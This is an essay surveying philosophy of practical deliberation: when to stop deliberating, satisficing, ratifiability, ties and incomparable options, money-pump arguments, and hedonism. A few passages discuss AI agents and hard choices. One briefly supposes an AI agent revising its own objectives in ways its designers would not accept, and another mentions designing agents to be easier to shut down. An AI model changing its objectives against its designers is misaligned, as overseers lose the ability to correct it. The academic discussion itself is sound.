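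Lipman replies that the regress is a problem for whoever is modelling the agent. The modeller begins with a list of actions and adds every way of finding out more about them. The agent may be unsure about these additions too, so the modeller adds ways of finding out about those. Lipman proves that this process, if continued long enough (possibly beyond every finite stage), reaches a list that already includes every way of investigating what is on it. The agent then takes whichever option on that list seems best to it, without going through the stages itself. Other economists have looked for conditions under which all the higher levels of deliberation lead to the same action, so that it doesn't matter at which of them the agent stops.

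Thorstad doubts that these infinite lists have much to do with the problems people face. He also objects to inferring that an action is rational because a rational procedure produced it. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. Relying on quick methods may be sensible overall, since checking everything takes effort, but the answer is still bad. Thorstad would rather separately assess the action, the deliberation and the choice of how to deliberate.

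That seems right for the courier. Suppose its builder programmed it to compare routes for one minute and then go. The courier never decides how long to think, so the regress doesn't begin. The builder may have chosen a bad limit, and even with a good one the courier may take the wrong route. The regress is only a problem if an agent has to justify its way of deciding before it can use it.

### Is "good enough" a rival to "best"?

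A common way to stop searching is to satisfice, which means taking the first option that is good enough. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, argues that even someone who wants their life as a whole to go as well as possible should often do this. The philosopher Jay Rosenberg listed the features he wanted in a house and decided to buy the first one that had at least 85% of them. The first house he saw scored 85%, so he bought it, and he was still living there when Schmidtz wrote. There may well have been a better house, but looking for it would have taken time from other things he cared about.

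A maximiser could instead try to calculate exactly when to stop looking. Schmidtz replies that this calculation needs information too. To know when to stop looking for a better toothpaste, you would have to estimate your chances of finding one, and toothpaste doesn't matter enough to justify the research.

Satisficing can lead to poor choices. Thorstad describes someone who will book the first hotel that costs less than $150, is within five miles of a conference, has three stars and serves breakfast. This person might turn down an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away and then book a barely adequate one for nearly $150. A maximiser can accept an occasional result like this if the rule saves enough time.

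Satisficing becomes a rival to maximising when the agent already knows of a better option. The philosopher Michael Slote thinks that someone selling a house may rationally accept the first satisfactory offer, even if waiting a few days for a higher one would cost nothing and carry no risk. Schmidtz suspects that we find this reasonable only because turning down a good offer is risky in real life. He imagines a seller who gets offers of $200,000 and $210,000 at the same time, finds both satisfactory, and prefers the larger. The seller can't choose the smaller offer over the larger on the grounds that it is satisfactory, because both are. This is a good reply to Slote, though it wouldn't apply to a seller who valued moderation for its own sake. That seller would have a different objective and might be maximising it by taking less.

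Some searches have no best place to stop. Schmidtz borrows a case from the philosopher John Pollock, in which an immortal owns a bottle of wine that improves so fast that it is always better to wait another day. An immortal who always does what is better will never drink it. Skyrms makes the same point about information. An agent that never refuses free information will never act if there is always more to learn and it can always put off its decision. Good's theorem doesn't justify putting off the decision forever, because it compares choosing now with learning something and *then* choosing. The immortal does better to pick a date, such as New Year's Eve, than to never drink the wine, even though the day after would be better still.

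### Finding the options

The courier started with two routes to compare, but most agents have to work out what their options are. Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, observes that he can turn on a light by flicking the switch, but with enough ingenuity he could always think of other ways, such as training his dog to rub against the switch. If the courier realises it could deliver 14 parcels by using a farm track, Route B is no longer the best choice.

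Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, explains what makes something an option by contrasting falling out of a helicopter with reaching a junction on a hike. After the fall you will hit the ground whatever you think about it, but which way you turn at the junction depends on your beliefs and desires. Roughly, you can do something if different beliefs or desires would have led you to decide on it and so to do it. By this test the courier can take Route A, which List would call a possible option but not a rational one.

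An agent also has to describe its options in the right way. Suppose you are thinking of eating a berry from a bush. It is a blueberry, but for all you know it could be a poisonous tutsan berry. "Eat a blueberry" is something you can do, but if you evaluated your choice under that description, you would ignore the risk of poisoning. "Eat something" is too vague, because it doesn't distinguish the berry from a cracker in your bag. Schwarz proposes that an agent should be able to carry out every option on its list, and that the list should cover everything it can do. The list also shouldn't include redundant entries, such as "raise a hand" alongside "raise your left hand".

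These conditions are hard to satisfy if the agent is wrong about what it can do. Suppose it thinks its options are *A* and *B* when they are really *A* and *C*, and both *B* and *C* are better than *A*. It would be odd to recommend *B*, which the agent can't do, and unfair to criticise it for not doing *C*, which it doesn't know about. Schwarz's solution is to let the agent deliberate about "virtual" options, each of which corresponds to a decision it could make but doesn't describe what would happen as a result.

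Pollock considers actions that an agent may fail to perform. Suppose you would enjoy a film more than a book, but you can get to the cinema only by bus, and there is a 50% chance of a bus strike. The expected value of going to the cinema is an average over what might happen if you go, so it leaves out the chance that you can't. Decision analysts usually evaluate *trying* to go instead. Pollock replies that you may not even be able to try, and suggests evaluating conditional policies.

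The difference can be large. Suppose the courier could deliver 15 parcels by ferry, but the ferry sails only half the time, while Route B is worth 12. If the courier would deliver nothing on days when the ferry wasn't sailing, planning to take it is worth only 7.5, which is less than Route B. If the courier could turn back in time to take Route B, the policy "take the ferry if it's sailing, and otherwise Route B" is worth 13.5, which is more. So the courier has to work out what it would do if its first choice were unavailable before it can tell whether that choice is a good one.

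### When deliberating changes the evidence

The courier's choice of route isn't evidence about whether the road is open. Sometimes, though, an agent's inclination to do something is evidence about what would happen if it did. *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce 2009) discusses an example by the philosopher Andy Egan. You have a gun aimed at King Alfred. Killing him would bring a golden age, worth 10, but if you shoot and miss he will have you tortured, which is worth −10. Not shooting is worth 0. You may have a brain lesion that would make you miss, and you start with a 0.3 probability of having it. Of the people who have the lesion, 70% shoot. Of those who don't, only 10% shoot, but they never miss.

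Shooting is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, and looks like the better choice. But if you learned that you were going to shoot, the probability that you have the lesion would rise to 0.75 and shooting would be worth −5, so not shooting would look better. If you learned that you weren't going to shoot, the probability would fall to 0.125 and shooting would be worth 7.5, so shooting would look better again.

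Joyce uses a model by Skyrms in which the agent doesn't jump to whichever act looks best. It begins with a probability for each of its acts, and raises the probability of those that look better than average:

$$p_{t+1}(A)=p_t(A)\cdot\frac{U_t(A)}{\bar U_t},$$

where $U_t(A)$ is the expected utility of act *A* at stage *t* and $\bar U_t$ is the average over all the acts, weighted by their current probabilities. The agent then revises its other beliefs and repeats the process. (The formula needs positive utilities, so add 10 to each of the ones above.) You start with a 0.28 probability of shooting. This rises to about 0.35, then 0.42, then 0.47. As it rises, you become more confident that you have the lesion, so shooting looks less attractive. The process settles when the probability of shooting reaches 0.6, the probability of the lesion is 0.5, and both acts are equally good.

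The resting point depends on how you revise your beliefs. The calculation above holds fixed how likely you are to have the lesion if you shoot. If you instead hold fixed how likely people with and without the lesion are to shoot, you end up with a 0.4 probability of shooting. Joyce prefers this second method but admits to having no principled argument against the other. With either method, Joyce thinks you may shoot or refrain once you reach the resting point. Egan thinks you clearly shouldn't shoot, and takes the case to be a counterexample to causal decision theory. Joyce answers that the theory never required you to act on your first calculation, because you hadn't yet taken account of what you could learn about yourself from it. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it won't satisfy anyone who shares Egan's intuition.

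Deliberation doesn't always settle, and settling isn't always good. In an example from Skyrms, you must choose one of three shells, and a very good predictor has already hidden money according to which one she expected you to take:

| She expected | Shell 1 | Shell 2 | Shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell 1 | $0.10 | $0 | $0 |
| Shell 2 | $0 | $10 | $100 |
| Shell 3 | $0 | $200 | $20 |

Shell 1, which pays ten cents, is the only choice that you wouldn't want to change on learning that you were about to make it. If you start out equally inclined toward Shells 2 and 3, further deliberation will leave you undecided between them, and Skyrms supposes that you get nothing if you never decide. Given your initial beliefs, Shell 2 is worth about $105, so you would do better to take it at once. Skyrms concludes that an agent should compare whole strategies for deliberating, taking into account the risk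 that they never produce a decision.

All this assumes that an agent can assign probabilities to its own acts while it is deciding between them. The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn deny that it can. One of their arguments starts from the idea that the odds at which you would bet on something reflect how probable you think it is. Suppose the courier is offered a free bet that pays out if it takes Route A. If the prize is 1 parcel, Route A is worth 11 in total, so the courier still takes Route B and the bet pays nothing. If the prize is 5 parcels, Route A is worth 15, so the courier takes it and wins. The courier's response depends on the size of the prize, so we can't infer from it how likely the courier previously thought it was to take Route A. Levi and Spohn add that such probabilities would be useless anyway, because an agent should choose an act for its consequences and not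 because it expects to perform it.

Joyce, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek have each defended act probabilities. The argument about betting may show only that bets are a bad way to measure them. A thermometer that heats the bath gives a misleading reading, but the water still had a temperature beforehand. People also seem to have opinions about what they will choose. Someone looking at a menu may think they will probably order the fish again, and still consider the other dishes.

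The charge of uselessness is fair for the courier, since Route B is worth 12 parcels however likely the courier is to take it. In the lesion case, how likely you are to shoot affects how likely you are to miss, so ignoring it would mean ignoring relevant evidence. But as Skyrms says, "If you know where you're going, you're already there," so Kapitan's point about certainty still holds.

Joyce thinks that until deliberation settles, these probabilities are predictions of what you will do, and that afterwards they measure how strongly you are drawn to each act. Someone who ends up with a 0.6 probability of shooting King Alfred is drawn more to shooting than to refraining, but both acts have the same expected utility, so this person has to pick.

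## What happens when two actions tie or cannot be ranked?

When the road is as likely to be open as shut, the courier's two routes tie. Philosophers usually illustrate such ties with Buridan's ass, a donkey named after the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan. The donkey stands halfway between two identical bundles of hay. Like the hungry man Aquinas considered, it has no reason to prefer either one, so it stays where it is and starves.

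*What can we Learn from Buridan's Ass?* asks whether the ass can take a bundle at all and, separately, whether it could do so rationally. It answers yes to both, which looks right once you list all the options. The ass can eat the left bundle, eat the right bundle or eat nothing. Starving is by far the worst option, so the ass has an excellent reason to eat one of the bundles, even though it has no reason to pick one over the other.

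The term "picking" comes from Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, who reserved "choosing" for decisions based on reasons. In Ullmann-Margalit's example, a supermarket shopper may have chosen tomato soup over chicken, but then just picks a can from the row of Campbell's. According to *The Concept of Picking*, an agent whose reasons don't single out one option has to fall back on a causal process that has nothing to do with reasons. The shopper might take the nearest can. The courier's code might take the first route on the list.

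The courier may still want to consider finding out more. Knowing for certain whether the road is open was worth 4 parcels when the chance was 0.6. At 0.5 it is worth 5, because asking first delivers an expected 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15 parcels, and setting off without asking delivers an expected 10. In this example, information is worth most at the exact tie. But if the courier can't get any, it has nothing left to deliberate about. Ullmann-Margalit (2007), in *Difficult Choices*, concludes more generally that no choice is difficult in principle for an agent that maximises some value, though it may at most be difficult to calculate.

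### The small improvement test

Many human choices that look like ties don't behave like ties. Suppose a graduate is offered two jobs, *A* at a law firm and *B* as a clarinettist in an orchestra. (Johan Gustafsson's *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) compares the same two careers.) She has thought about the offers for months and prefers neither. If they are equally good, she might as well toss a coin.

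To test this, suppose the law firm raises its offer by £500 a year. Call the improved offer *A+*. Then:

1. She prefers *A+* to *A*.
2. If *A* and *B* were equally good, *A+* would also be better than *B*, since it is better than something exactly as good as *B*.
3. She doesn't prefer *A+* to *B*. She wasn't hesitating over £500.
4. So *A* and *B* are not equally good.

She prefers neither offer, and they aren't equally good, so they are unranked. When the courier's routes tie, by contrast, one extra parcel on either route is enough to decide between them.

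In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) calls this the Small Improvement Argument and traces an early version to a 1974 paper by Ronald de Sousa. She points out that the comparison has to be in the same respect throughout. If the £500 makes the law job better as a source of income, but the graduate is comparing the two as vocations, the argument proves nothing. The improvement also has to be big enough to notice. In her example, someone can't decide between lemon sorbet and apple pie, and still can't after the waiter adds whipped cream to the pie. If you suspect one dollop is within the margin of error, you can add a second and some cinnamon.

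Options that an agent has compared and left unranked differ from options it hasn't compared yet. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, compares an agent with complete preferences to a calculator, which doesn't store the sum of every pair of numbers but can work out any sum when someone asks. The graduate, by contrast, has compared the options and still has no ranking.

### Optimal and maximal options

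If some options are unranked, "take the best one" may be an instruction that nobody can follow. The economist Amartya Sen therefore distinguished between optimal and maximal options. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no other is better:

$$\text{Opt}(X)=\{x\in X : x\succeq y \text{ for every } y\in X\},$$
$$\text{Max}(X)=\{x\in X : \text{there is no } y\in X \text{ with } y\succ x\}.$$

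Here $\succeq$ means "at least as good as" and $\succ$ means "better than". When preferences are complete, the two sets are the same, because any option that isn't worse than another is at least as good as it. Now suppose the graduate can have *A*, *A+* or *B*. None of them is optimal, because neither *A+* nor *B* is at least as good as the other. But *A+* and *B* are both maximal, and *A* isn't, because *A+* is better. She can rule out the lower salary, which leaves *A+* and *B* as eligible options.

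Sen applied this to Buridan's ass. If the ass can't rank the bundles, neither is optimal, but both are maximal, and it should eat one of them. The definition of a maximiser used so far requires an optimal option. Sen thought choosing a maximal option was enough, and in this looser sense the graduate can be a maximiser too.

### Why can't the graduate rank them?

Philosophers disagree about what is going on in cases like this, and their answers leave different amounts for her to deliberate about.

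The simplest explanation is that one career is better for her, or they are exactly equal, and she doesn't know which. If so, she should keep gathering evidence until it stops being worth the effort, and then act on her best estimate. But this doesn't explain why the £500 makes no difference. Suppose she thinks the law job is equally likely to be worth 50 or 70 to her, and the orchestra equally likely to be worth 40 or 80. Each has an expected value of 60. If the extra salary is worth 1, the law job rises to 61, and an agent that maximises expected utility should take it. To explain why she is still undecided, a defender of this view has to say that she doesn't know her own expected values either, or that she is making a mistake.

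A different objection from Chang is that people have authority over some comparisons. Once you have tasted both desserts, no further fact could show that the sorbet tastes better to you right now. That is plausible for desserts, though people sometimes misjudge what they are enjoying, but it is harder to claim the same authority over what the next forty years in a law firm would be like. Chang replies that practical certainty is enough. You can be sure enough that you turned off the kitchen lights not to go back and check, and in some cases you can be equally sure that neither option is better and that they aren't equal.

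On another view, a version of which John Broome defends, "better" is vague. There may be no exact salary at which the law job becomes better than the orchestra, just as there is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald. The graduate could then deliberate about how to make her standard more precise, though nothing would require her to choose one way over another. Chang objects that this makes the choice too easy. If vagueness were the only problem, it would always be permissible to make the concept precise arbitrarily, but choosing a career doesn't seem to be something you can settle by stipulation. A defender of vagueness could reply that people dislike tossing a coin over a career because so much depends on it, which would be true whatever makes the options hard to rank.

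Joseph Raz thought that such options are incomparable, so that none of "better", "worse" and "equal" applies. In his view, reasons make several options eligible, and then the will selects one. This need not be irrational. If the graduate joins the orchestra for the sake of the music, she acts for a good reason, although it doesn't defeat the reasons for becoming a lawyer. She can deliberate about which options are eligible and what favours each, but her deliberation will end before she has chosen.

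In earlier work, Chang argued against incomparability roughly as follows. The law job is clearly better than a job with a dreadful orchestra that has no pay and no audience, so those two are comparable. A series of small improvements could turn that orchestra into the one that made the offer. Chang thinks that no such improvement could make comparable options incomparable, so the real offers must be comparable too. This looks a lot like the argument that there are no heaps because one grain never makes the difference, so people who favour vagueness will not be persuaded.

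Chang thinks there is a fourth way for two options to compare. They can be "on a par", meaning very different in quality but in the same neighbourhood of value overall. In an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she says that when philosophy and law are on a par, a person can commit herself to philosophy and so create a new reason to be a philosopher. Or she can drift into whichever option offers the least resistance, which Chang thinks would be a shame.

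It is not obvious how committing differs from picking. If the graduate had a reason to commit to the orchestra rather than to the law, the options wouldn't have been on a par, so the commitment seems arbitrary. The difference may show up later. Suppose a week after she accepts the orchestra's offer, the law firm rings to offer another £500. If Chang is right, having committed to the orchestra gives her more reason to stay than she had before, whereas merely picking it would not.

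### The money pump

Unranked options can also cause trouble when an agent makes several choices in a row. Economists and philosophers have used this to argue that rational agents must have complete preferences, which is one of the conditions for representing them as maximising expected utility. The argument uses a "money pump", a series of trades that leaves an agent with less than it started with. Suppose the graduate already holds *A+*, the law job at the higher salary, and knows in advance what a trader will offer her.

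1. The trader offers her *B*, the orchestra, in exchange for *A+*. She doesn't prefer *A+* to *B*, so her preferences permit the swap. She takes it.
2. The trader offers her *A*, the law job at the lower salary, in exchange for *B*. She doesn't prefer *B* to *A*, so her preferences permit this swap too. She takes it.
3. She now has the job she started with, at £500 a year less.

If *A* and *B* had been exactly equal, she would have preferred *A+* to *B* and refused the first swap. The courier is safe from this trick for the same reason.

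The graduate doesn't have to lose, though, because her preferences also permit her to refuse the second swap, and then the trader has only exchanged one job for another. Gustafsson accepts that this makes the scheme a poor way to exploit anyone, but argues that she should still have refused the first swap as a precaution, because it could lead to something worse than *A+* and couldn't lead to anything better.

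He then shows that an agent who takes this precaution can be forced to lose money. Suppose the graduate holds the law job, and a fee of £200 is too small to settle her choice between careers. She knows that the trader will make up to four offers, and that the first one she accepts will be the last:

1. Pay £100 and keep the law job.
2. Pay £200 and keep the law job.
3. Swap to the orchestra for free.
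4. Swap to the orchestra and pay £100.

If she refuses all four offers, she keeps the law job and pays nothing. We can work out what she will do by reasoning backwards from the last offer. There she can't rank the law job against the orchestra less £100, so she might accept or refuse. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her with the orchestra less £100, which is worse than the orchestra for free, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the orchestra for free. So she would accept the third offer. At the second offer, she is therefore choosing between the law job less £200 and the orchestra. She can't rank these, so she might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave her with the law job less £200, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the law job less £100. So she accepts the first offer and pays £100 to keep a job she could have kept for free.

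### Remembering what you turned down

Elliott Thornley proposes a simple defence in *There are no coherence theorems*. An agent can adopt a policy of never taking an option that it ranks below one it has already turned down. The graduate who has given up *A+* for *B* can then refuse *A* without going against her preferences, because she didn't prefer *A* to *B*.

The policy also keeps the graduate from losing money on the four offers. Once she has refused the free swap to the orchestra, she can't accept the same swap for £100. Once she has refused to pay £100 to keep the law job, she can't pay £200. If she refuses the first offer, she will therefore end up with either the law job or the orchestra without paying anything. The law job is better than the law job less £100, and the orchestra is not worse, so she has no reason to pay.

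Thornley argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if those preferences are transitive and the agent knows what offers are coming and can work backwards from them. To require this, the policy would have to forbid an option *x* because the agent had turned down a better option, *t*, and leave it only with *y*, which it likes less than *x*. By transitivity, *t* is also better than *y*. But an agent that could see this coming would have taken *t*.

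The policy needs an exception for agents that can't predict what will happen. Suppose the graduate gives up *A+* for the orchestra and the orchestra then goes bankrupt. The law firm offers her *A*, and her only alternative is unemployment. Both are worse than *A+*, so the policy as stated forbids both, but she should take the job. Thornley would say that she loses out because she didn't know the orchestra would go bankrupt, not because her preferences are faulty. That seems right, but anyone building an agent to follow the policy would still have to add "unless everything left is worse".

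Gustafsson's more basic objection is that only the options still open should matter to the graduate. When the trader makes the second offer, *A+* is no longer available, so the fact that she once had it is a sunk cost. Gustafsson also argues that it is irrational to follow a plan you would now prefer to abandon. This second criticism doesn't apply to Thornley's policy, which never requires that because it only settles choices that the agent's preferences leave open.

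The point about sunk costs is harder to answer if we are asking what rationality requires. If the graduate's preferences allow her to take *A*, it is not clear why her history should forbid it. But people often keep track of what they have given up to avoid repeatedly reversing their choices, and this doesn't seem foolish. Whether rationality requires the policy matters less to someone designing an agent. The agent only has to remember what it has turned down, and then the money pump gives no reason to expect it to end up with complete preferences.

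The researcher John Wentworth suggested a cruder defence, in which an agent trades only for something it strictly prefers to what it has. This blocks the swap from *A+* to *B*, but it also stops an agent that starts with *A* from swapping to *B* and then to *A+*, so that agent never gets the higher salary. *Why Not Subagents* claims that an agent that avoids all such losses ends up maximising utility. Thornley replies that this conclusion comes from considering only one short-sighted trading rule.

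They may both have a point. An observer who sees the graduate swap *A+* for *B* and then refuse *A* could describe her as an agent with complete preferences who likes the orchestra best. If she had kept *A+*, the observer could have described her as one who likes the law best. Each description would fit the choice she made, but nothing about her settled in advance which would be true. Thornley is interested in such agents partly because he hopes they would be easier to shut down.

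### Can an optimiser recognise a hard choice?

The same problem arises for machines, because designers often give them more than one objective. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, presented at FAccT 2026, Wang (2025) argues that current AI agents can't identify unranked options and couldn't resolve a choice between them if they did. Wang calls these the Identification Problem and the Resolution Problem.

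A common way to handle several objectives is to weight them. A self-driving car's planner scores each path on safety, comfort, progress and energy use, multiplies each score by a weight that engineers have set, and takes the path with the best total. Because the totals are numbers, two paths can tie, but they can always be compared. The engineers may have been unsure how much safety to trade for comfort, but the planner compares the paths as if there were an exact answer.

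The other way is to list the undominated options. An option is undominated if no alternative is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Wang describes how researchers used this method to study the allocation of livers from deceased donors. They simulated hundreds of policies and recorded total deaths, inequality between regions and the distance organs travelled. Then they discarded the dominated policies and left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

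Wang gives two reasons why such a list is not the same as a list of hard choices. First, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake are both undominated if one of the objectives is cake, but nobody would find that choice hard. Second, suppose a shopper can have either three apples and four oranges or one apple and seven oranges. Neither bundle dominates the other, whether the shopper values them equally or can't rank them. In Sen's terms, the method finds options that are maximal under a standard on which one option beats another only if it is at least as good in every respect. The shopper's own preferences usually rank many more pairs than this standard does.

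A machine's uncertainty about what to do doesn't show that two actions tie. It may give each a probability of 0.5 because they are equally good or because it lacks the information to rank them.

Wang suggests a way round the Identification Problem, based on an idea from Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz. They propose that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. An agent could therefore contain several scoring models with slightly different weights, and treat a choice as hard when the models disagree. Suppose it has to choose between a holiday in Lisbon, which scores 8 for price and 5 for architecture, and one in Barcelona, which scores 5 for price and 8 for architecture. One model gives price a weight of 0.45 and the other gives it 0.55, with the rest going to architecture:

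| | Price weighted 0.45 | Price weighted 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 6.35 | 6.65 |
| Barcelona | 6.65 | 6.35 |

The two models rank the cities differently, so the agent has no preference. If a cheaper flight raises Lisbon's price score to 8.2, Lisbon's totals become 6.44 and 6.76. The models still rank the cities differently, so the agent still has no preference and passes the small improvement test. An agent using a single model with a weight of 0.5 would have scored the cities equally at first and then chosen Lisbon once the flight became cheaper.

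So the Identification Problem affects agents with one fixed set of weights, not everything that optimises. Wang agrees that the problem may be solvable, but hasn't tested this solution. With this solution, the choice oddly stops being hard as soon as Lisbon's price score passes about 8.67. Somebody also has to decide which weights are permissible, and people who can't say exactly how much architecture is worth may not be able to say exactly where the permissible range ends.

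Wang doesn't count large language models as an exception. If you ask one about Lisbon and Barcelona, it may well say that the choice is hard and explain why. But Wang thinks it is only playing the part of someone making a decision, since it doesn't itself want to save money or see Gaudí's buildings. This argument isn't very convincing for an agent that goes on to book the flights, because a human travel agent can also choose Lisbon for a client without wanting to go there.

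A related difficulty is inferring people's preferences from their choices. If someone books a trip to Lisbon, they may have preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by thinking about it. The booking looks the same in each case. An agent that learns from many such bookings may therefore learn a ranking that the people who made them never had.

The Resolution Problem would remain even if an agent could identify its hard choices. Wang borrows Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who must either join the Free French or stay with his mother. To resolve this choice in Wang's sense, the student has to form a preference by deliberating, where he had none before, and so change what he cares about; tossing a coin wouldn't count. Wang thinks AI agents can't resolve hard choices this way because no known technology lets them revise their objectives as people do. Some systems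 modify their own reward models, but only under learning rules that people designed for human purposes.

It isn't clear how deep this difference goes. Nobody designed Sartre's student, but he also didn't choose the psychology he uses to revise his aims. Wang also doubts whether we should want machines with this ability. An agent that can change its objectives to resolve a hard choice might change them in ways its designers wouldn't accept.

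### Should machines hand hard choices to people?

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that designers build machines to recognise hard choices and let people make them. She thinks a machine could permissibly toss a coin if its options were uncertain, incomparable or vague. But when options are on a par, she argues, the way they compare never permits a coin toss, so the machine should stop and wait for a person to commit to one.

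In the Cherwell interview, she considers the objection that a machine without this ability would go wrong only in hard cases. She compares such a machine to well-meaning parents who tell you to become a doctor and tell you whom to marry. Each piece of advice may be acceptable, since the options were on a par. But if you always followed it, you would become the person your parents wanted and give up your part in deciding who to be. This is a good reason not to let a machine choose your career, even if it never chooses badly, but a much weaker reason not to let it choose between two delivery routes.

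Wang criticises Chang for not saying which kinds of AI she means, and for defining hard choices in terms of reasons, which Wang thinks no machine responds to. Wang also points out that people have used ordinary software to make decisions for decades without requiring it to recognise hard choices. Some machines can't wait for a person to decide, and a car that handed control to its passenger whenever two paths were hard to compare would be useless and probably dangerous. Wang also thinks that tossing a coin between Lisbon and Barcelona would be fine.

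The objection about waiting is stronger for cars than for careers, where a few days' delay does little harm. Even for fast decisions, people can sometimes make the hard choice beforehand. In the liver study, the policymakers have time to argue about how much regional equality is worth. Once they adopt a policy, it ranks the patients automatically whenever an organ arrives. Similarly, a car's designers could ask the public how to weigh passengers' safety against cyclists' safety. The car would then have a complete ranking of its paths and no hard choice left to make, because people would have made it when they set the weights.

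## Can pleasure be the one objective that settles every choice?

The graduate couldn't rank the law firm against the orchestra because she cared about several things, and the two careers offered them in different amounts. Suppose she becomes a hedonist, someone who thinks pleasure is the only thing good in itself. Money, music and the respect of her colleagues then matter to her only for the pleasure they bring. Her choice begins to look like the courier's, because either one career will give her more pleasure or they will tie, and she only has to find out which.

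Pleasure has long been the favourite candidate for a single objective. People find it in smelling roses, eating chocolate and learning that someone loves them back, so an agent that wants only pleasure can still lead a varied life. If pleasure is the same thing in each case, the agent can compare any two pursuits by how much pleasure each gives.

### The art of measurement

In Plato's *Protagoras* (Lamb's 1924 translation), Socrates discusses people who say they know what is best but do something else because pleasure overcomes them. He argues that their only standard is pleasure and pain. They call overindulgence bad because it leads to disease and poverty, which are painful, and they call surgery good, although it hurts, because it leads to health. But if "good" and "pleasant" name the same thing, their excuse becomes absurd, because they are saying that someone did something he knew was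 bad because the good overcame him.

Socrates thinks that what people call being overcome by pleasure is only ignorance, a mistake in measuring pleasures and pains. A pleasure now seems greater than a pain next year, just as nearby objects look larger than distant ones. An "art of measurement" would correct for this. Someone who had mastered it would weigh all the pleasures and pains together, near and far, and take the course with the better balance.

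Scholars disagree about whether Plato meant Socrates to be sincere. Richardson, in *Measurement, Pleasure, and Practical Science in Plato's Protagoras*, notes that almost everyone who writes about the passage reads it as treating pleasure as a single homogeneous measure. The argument seems to need this assumption. If the pleasure of eating cake differed in kind from the pleasure of being healthy, someone could know exactly how large both were and still choose the cake, because health wouldn't make up for missing the cake.

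In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Jeremy Bentham set out what one would have to measure. The value to someone of a pleasure considered by itself depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and "propinquity", or nearness in time. To judge an act, one also considers its fecundity (the chance that more pleasures will follow) and its purity (the chance that pains won't follow). If the act affects several people, one repeats the sum for each. Nearness is a little surprising on this list, since Socrates thought it misled people and Bentham already counts certainty separately.

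If we leave nearness out, and suppose that each pleasure keeps the same intensity while it lasts, a simple way to write the sum for an act *A* is

$$V(A)=\sum_i p_i\, I_i\, D_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that *A* leads to feeling *i*, $I_i$ is its intensity (negative for pains) and $D_i$ is its duration. This is expected utility again, with pleasure as the utility. Bentham didn't expect anyone to go through the whole process before every decision, only to keep it in view. The economist Jevons, in *The theory of political economy*, later took over Bentham's list as the way to treat pleasure and pain as magnitudes.

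The Victorian philosopher Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, describes how one person could use pleasure as the standard for choice. You imagine the series of feelings each course is likely to bring, judge which series is preferable on the whole, allowing for probabilities, and take that course. You can ignore plainly foolish options and remote contingencies, as a general does in planning a march. The philosopher T.H. Green objected that nobody can add pleasures together, because each is over before the next begins. Sidgwick replied that hours also pass one at a time, yet we can add them.

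The method makes the strong assumption, as Sidgwick says, that every pleasure and pain stands in a definite ratio to every other, measured from a neutral zero. A weaker pleasure would then equal a more intense one in amount if it lasted long enough.

### Rawls's argument that the conflict comes back

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) explains that people want a single standard because they have many aims and no ready way to compare them when they conflict. A dominant end, to which every other aim was subordinate, would solve this because people would then only have to deliberate about means. According to Rawls, people who look for a dominant end want a method of choice that they can follow themselves, that applies generally, and that is sure to find the best option if they have the information and can do the calculations.

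Happiness can't be this end if, as Rawls thinks, people become happy by carrying out a rational plan of life, because they would need the plan first. Wealth or power would be definite enough, but it would be inhuman never to moderate the pursuit of power for anything else. Ignatius of Loyola proposed serving God, but this leaves many choices open where God's intentions are unclear. The hedonist therefore settles on agreeable feeling, which is more definite than happiness and seems less fanatical than power because people can find it in almost anything.

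Rawls replies that making pleasure the single objective is just as fanatical. To calculate with pleasure, we have to treat it as a particular attribute of feeling, and someone who prefers one attribute of feeling to everything else is as unbalanced as someone who wants only wealth. Many people will agree. This is a reason not to be a hedonist, but it doesn't show that a hedonist would be unable to decide what to do.

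Rawls's other objection is that agreeable feelings come in different kinds, and even within one kind we have to trade intensity against duration. Aristotle's good man would rather have a year of noble life than many humdrum ones, and Petrarch said that a thousand pleasures are not worth one pain. Rawls argues that such judgements need a standard more basic than pleasure or pain, which you can only get by considering all your inclinations and desires and making up your mind. So the problem of having many ends "arises all over again within the class of subjective feelings."

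Suppose the graduate can go to a concert that will give her two hours of intense pleasure, or take a walk that will give her five hours of mild pleasure. If the intensities are 3 for the concert and 1 for the walk, the concert scores 6 and the walk 5. But perhaps she can truthfully say only that the concert's pleasure is more intense. Then intensities of 2 and 1 describe her feelings just as well, and the concert scores 4 and the walk 5. Unless there is a fact about whether the concert's pleasure is three times as intense or only twice, the formula doesn't settle her choice, and the concert and the walk could be unranked, as her careers were.

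Sidgwick considered whether pleasure might be a quality of feeling, like sweetness, that we can feel more or less of but can't define. But when he reflected on the full range of pleasures, the only thing he found they had in common was that people who have them find them desirable. So he defined pleasure as a feeling that one apprehends as desirable when one has it or, in comparisons, as preferable. Rawls objects that this definition makes hedonism impossible to follow, because if the greater pleasure is just the feeling you prefer, you can't find out which feeling to prefer by measuring the pleasure.

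This is slightly unfair to Sidgwick, who defined pleasure by what you prefer when you consider a feeling only as a feeling, apart from its causes and consequences. That is narrower than what you prefer overall, and you can be wrong about it in advance, as when you expect to enjoy a party and then wish you were at home. But his definition can't help someone who knows exactly what two feelings will be like and still doesn't know which to prefer.

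Rawls thinks that borrowing a utility function from economics wouldn't help the hedonist, because the function only records the outcome of a consumer's deliberations and isn't a procedure for reaching it.

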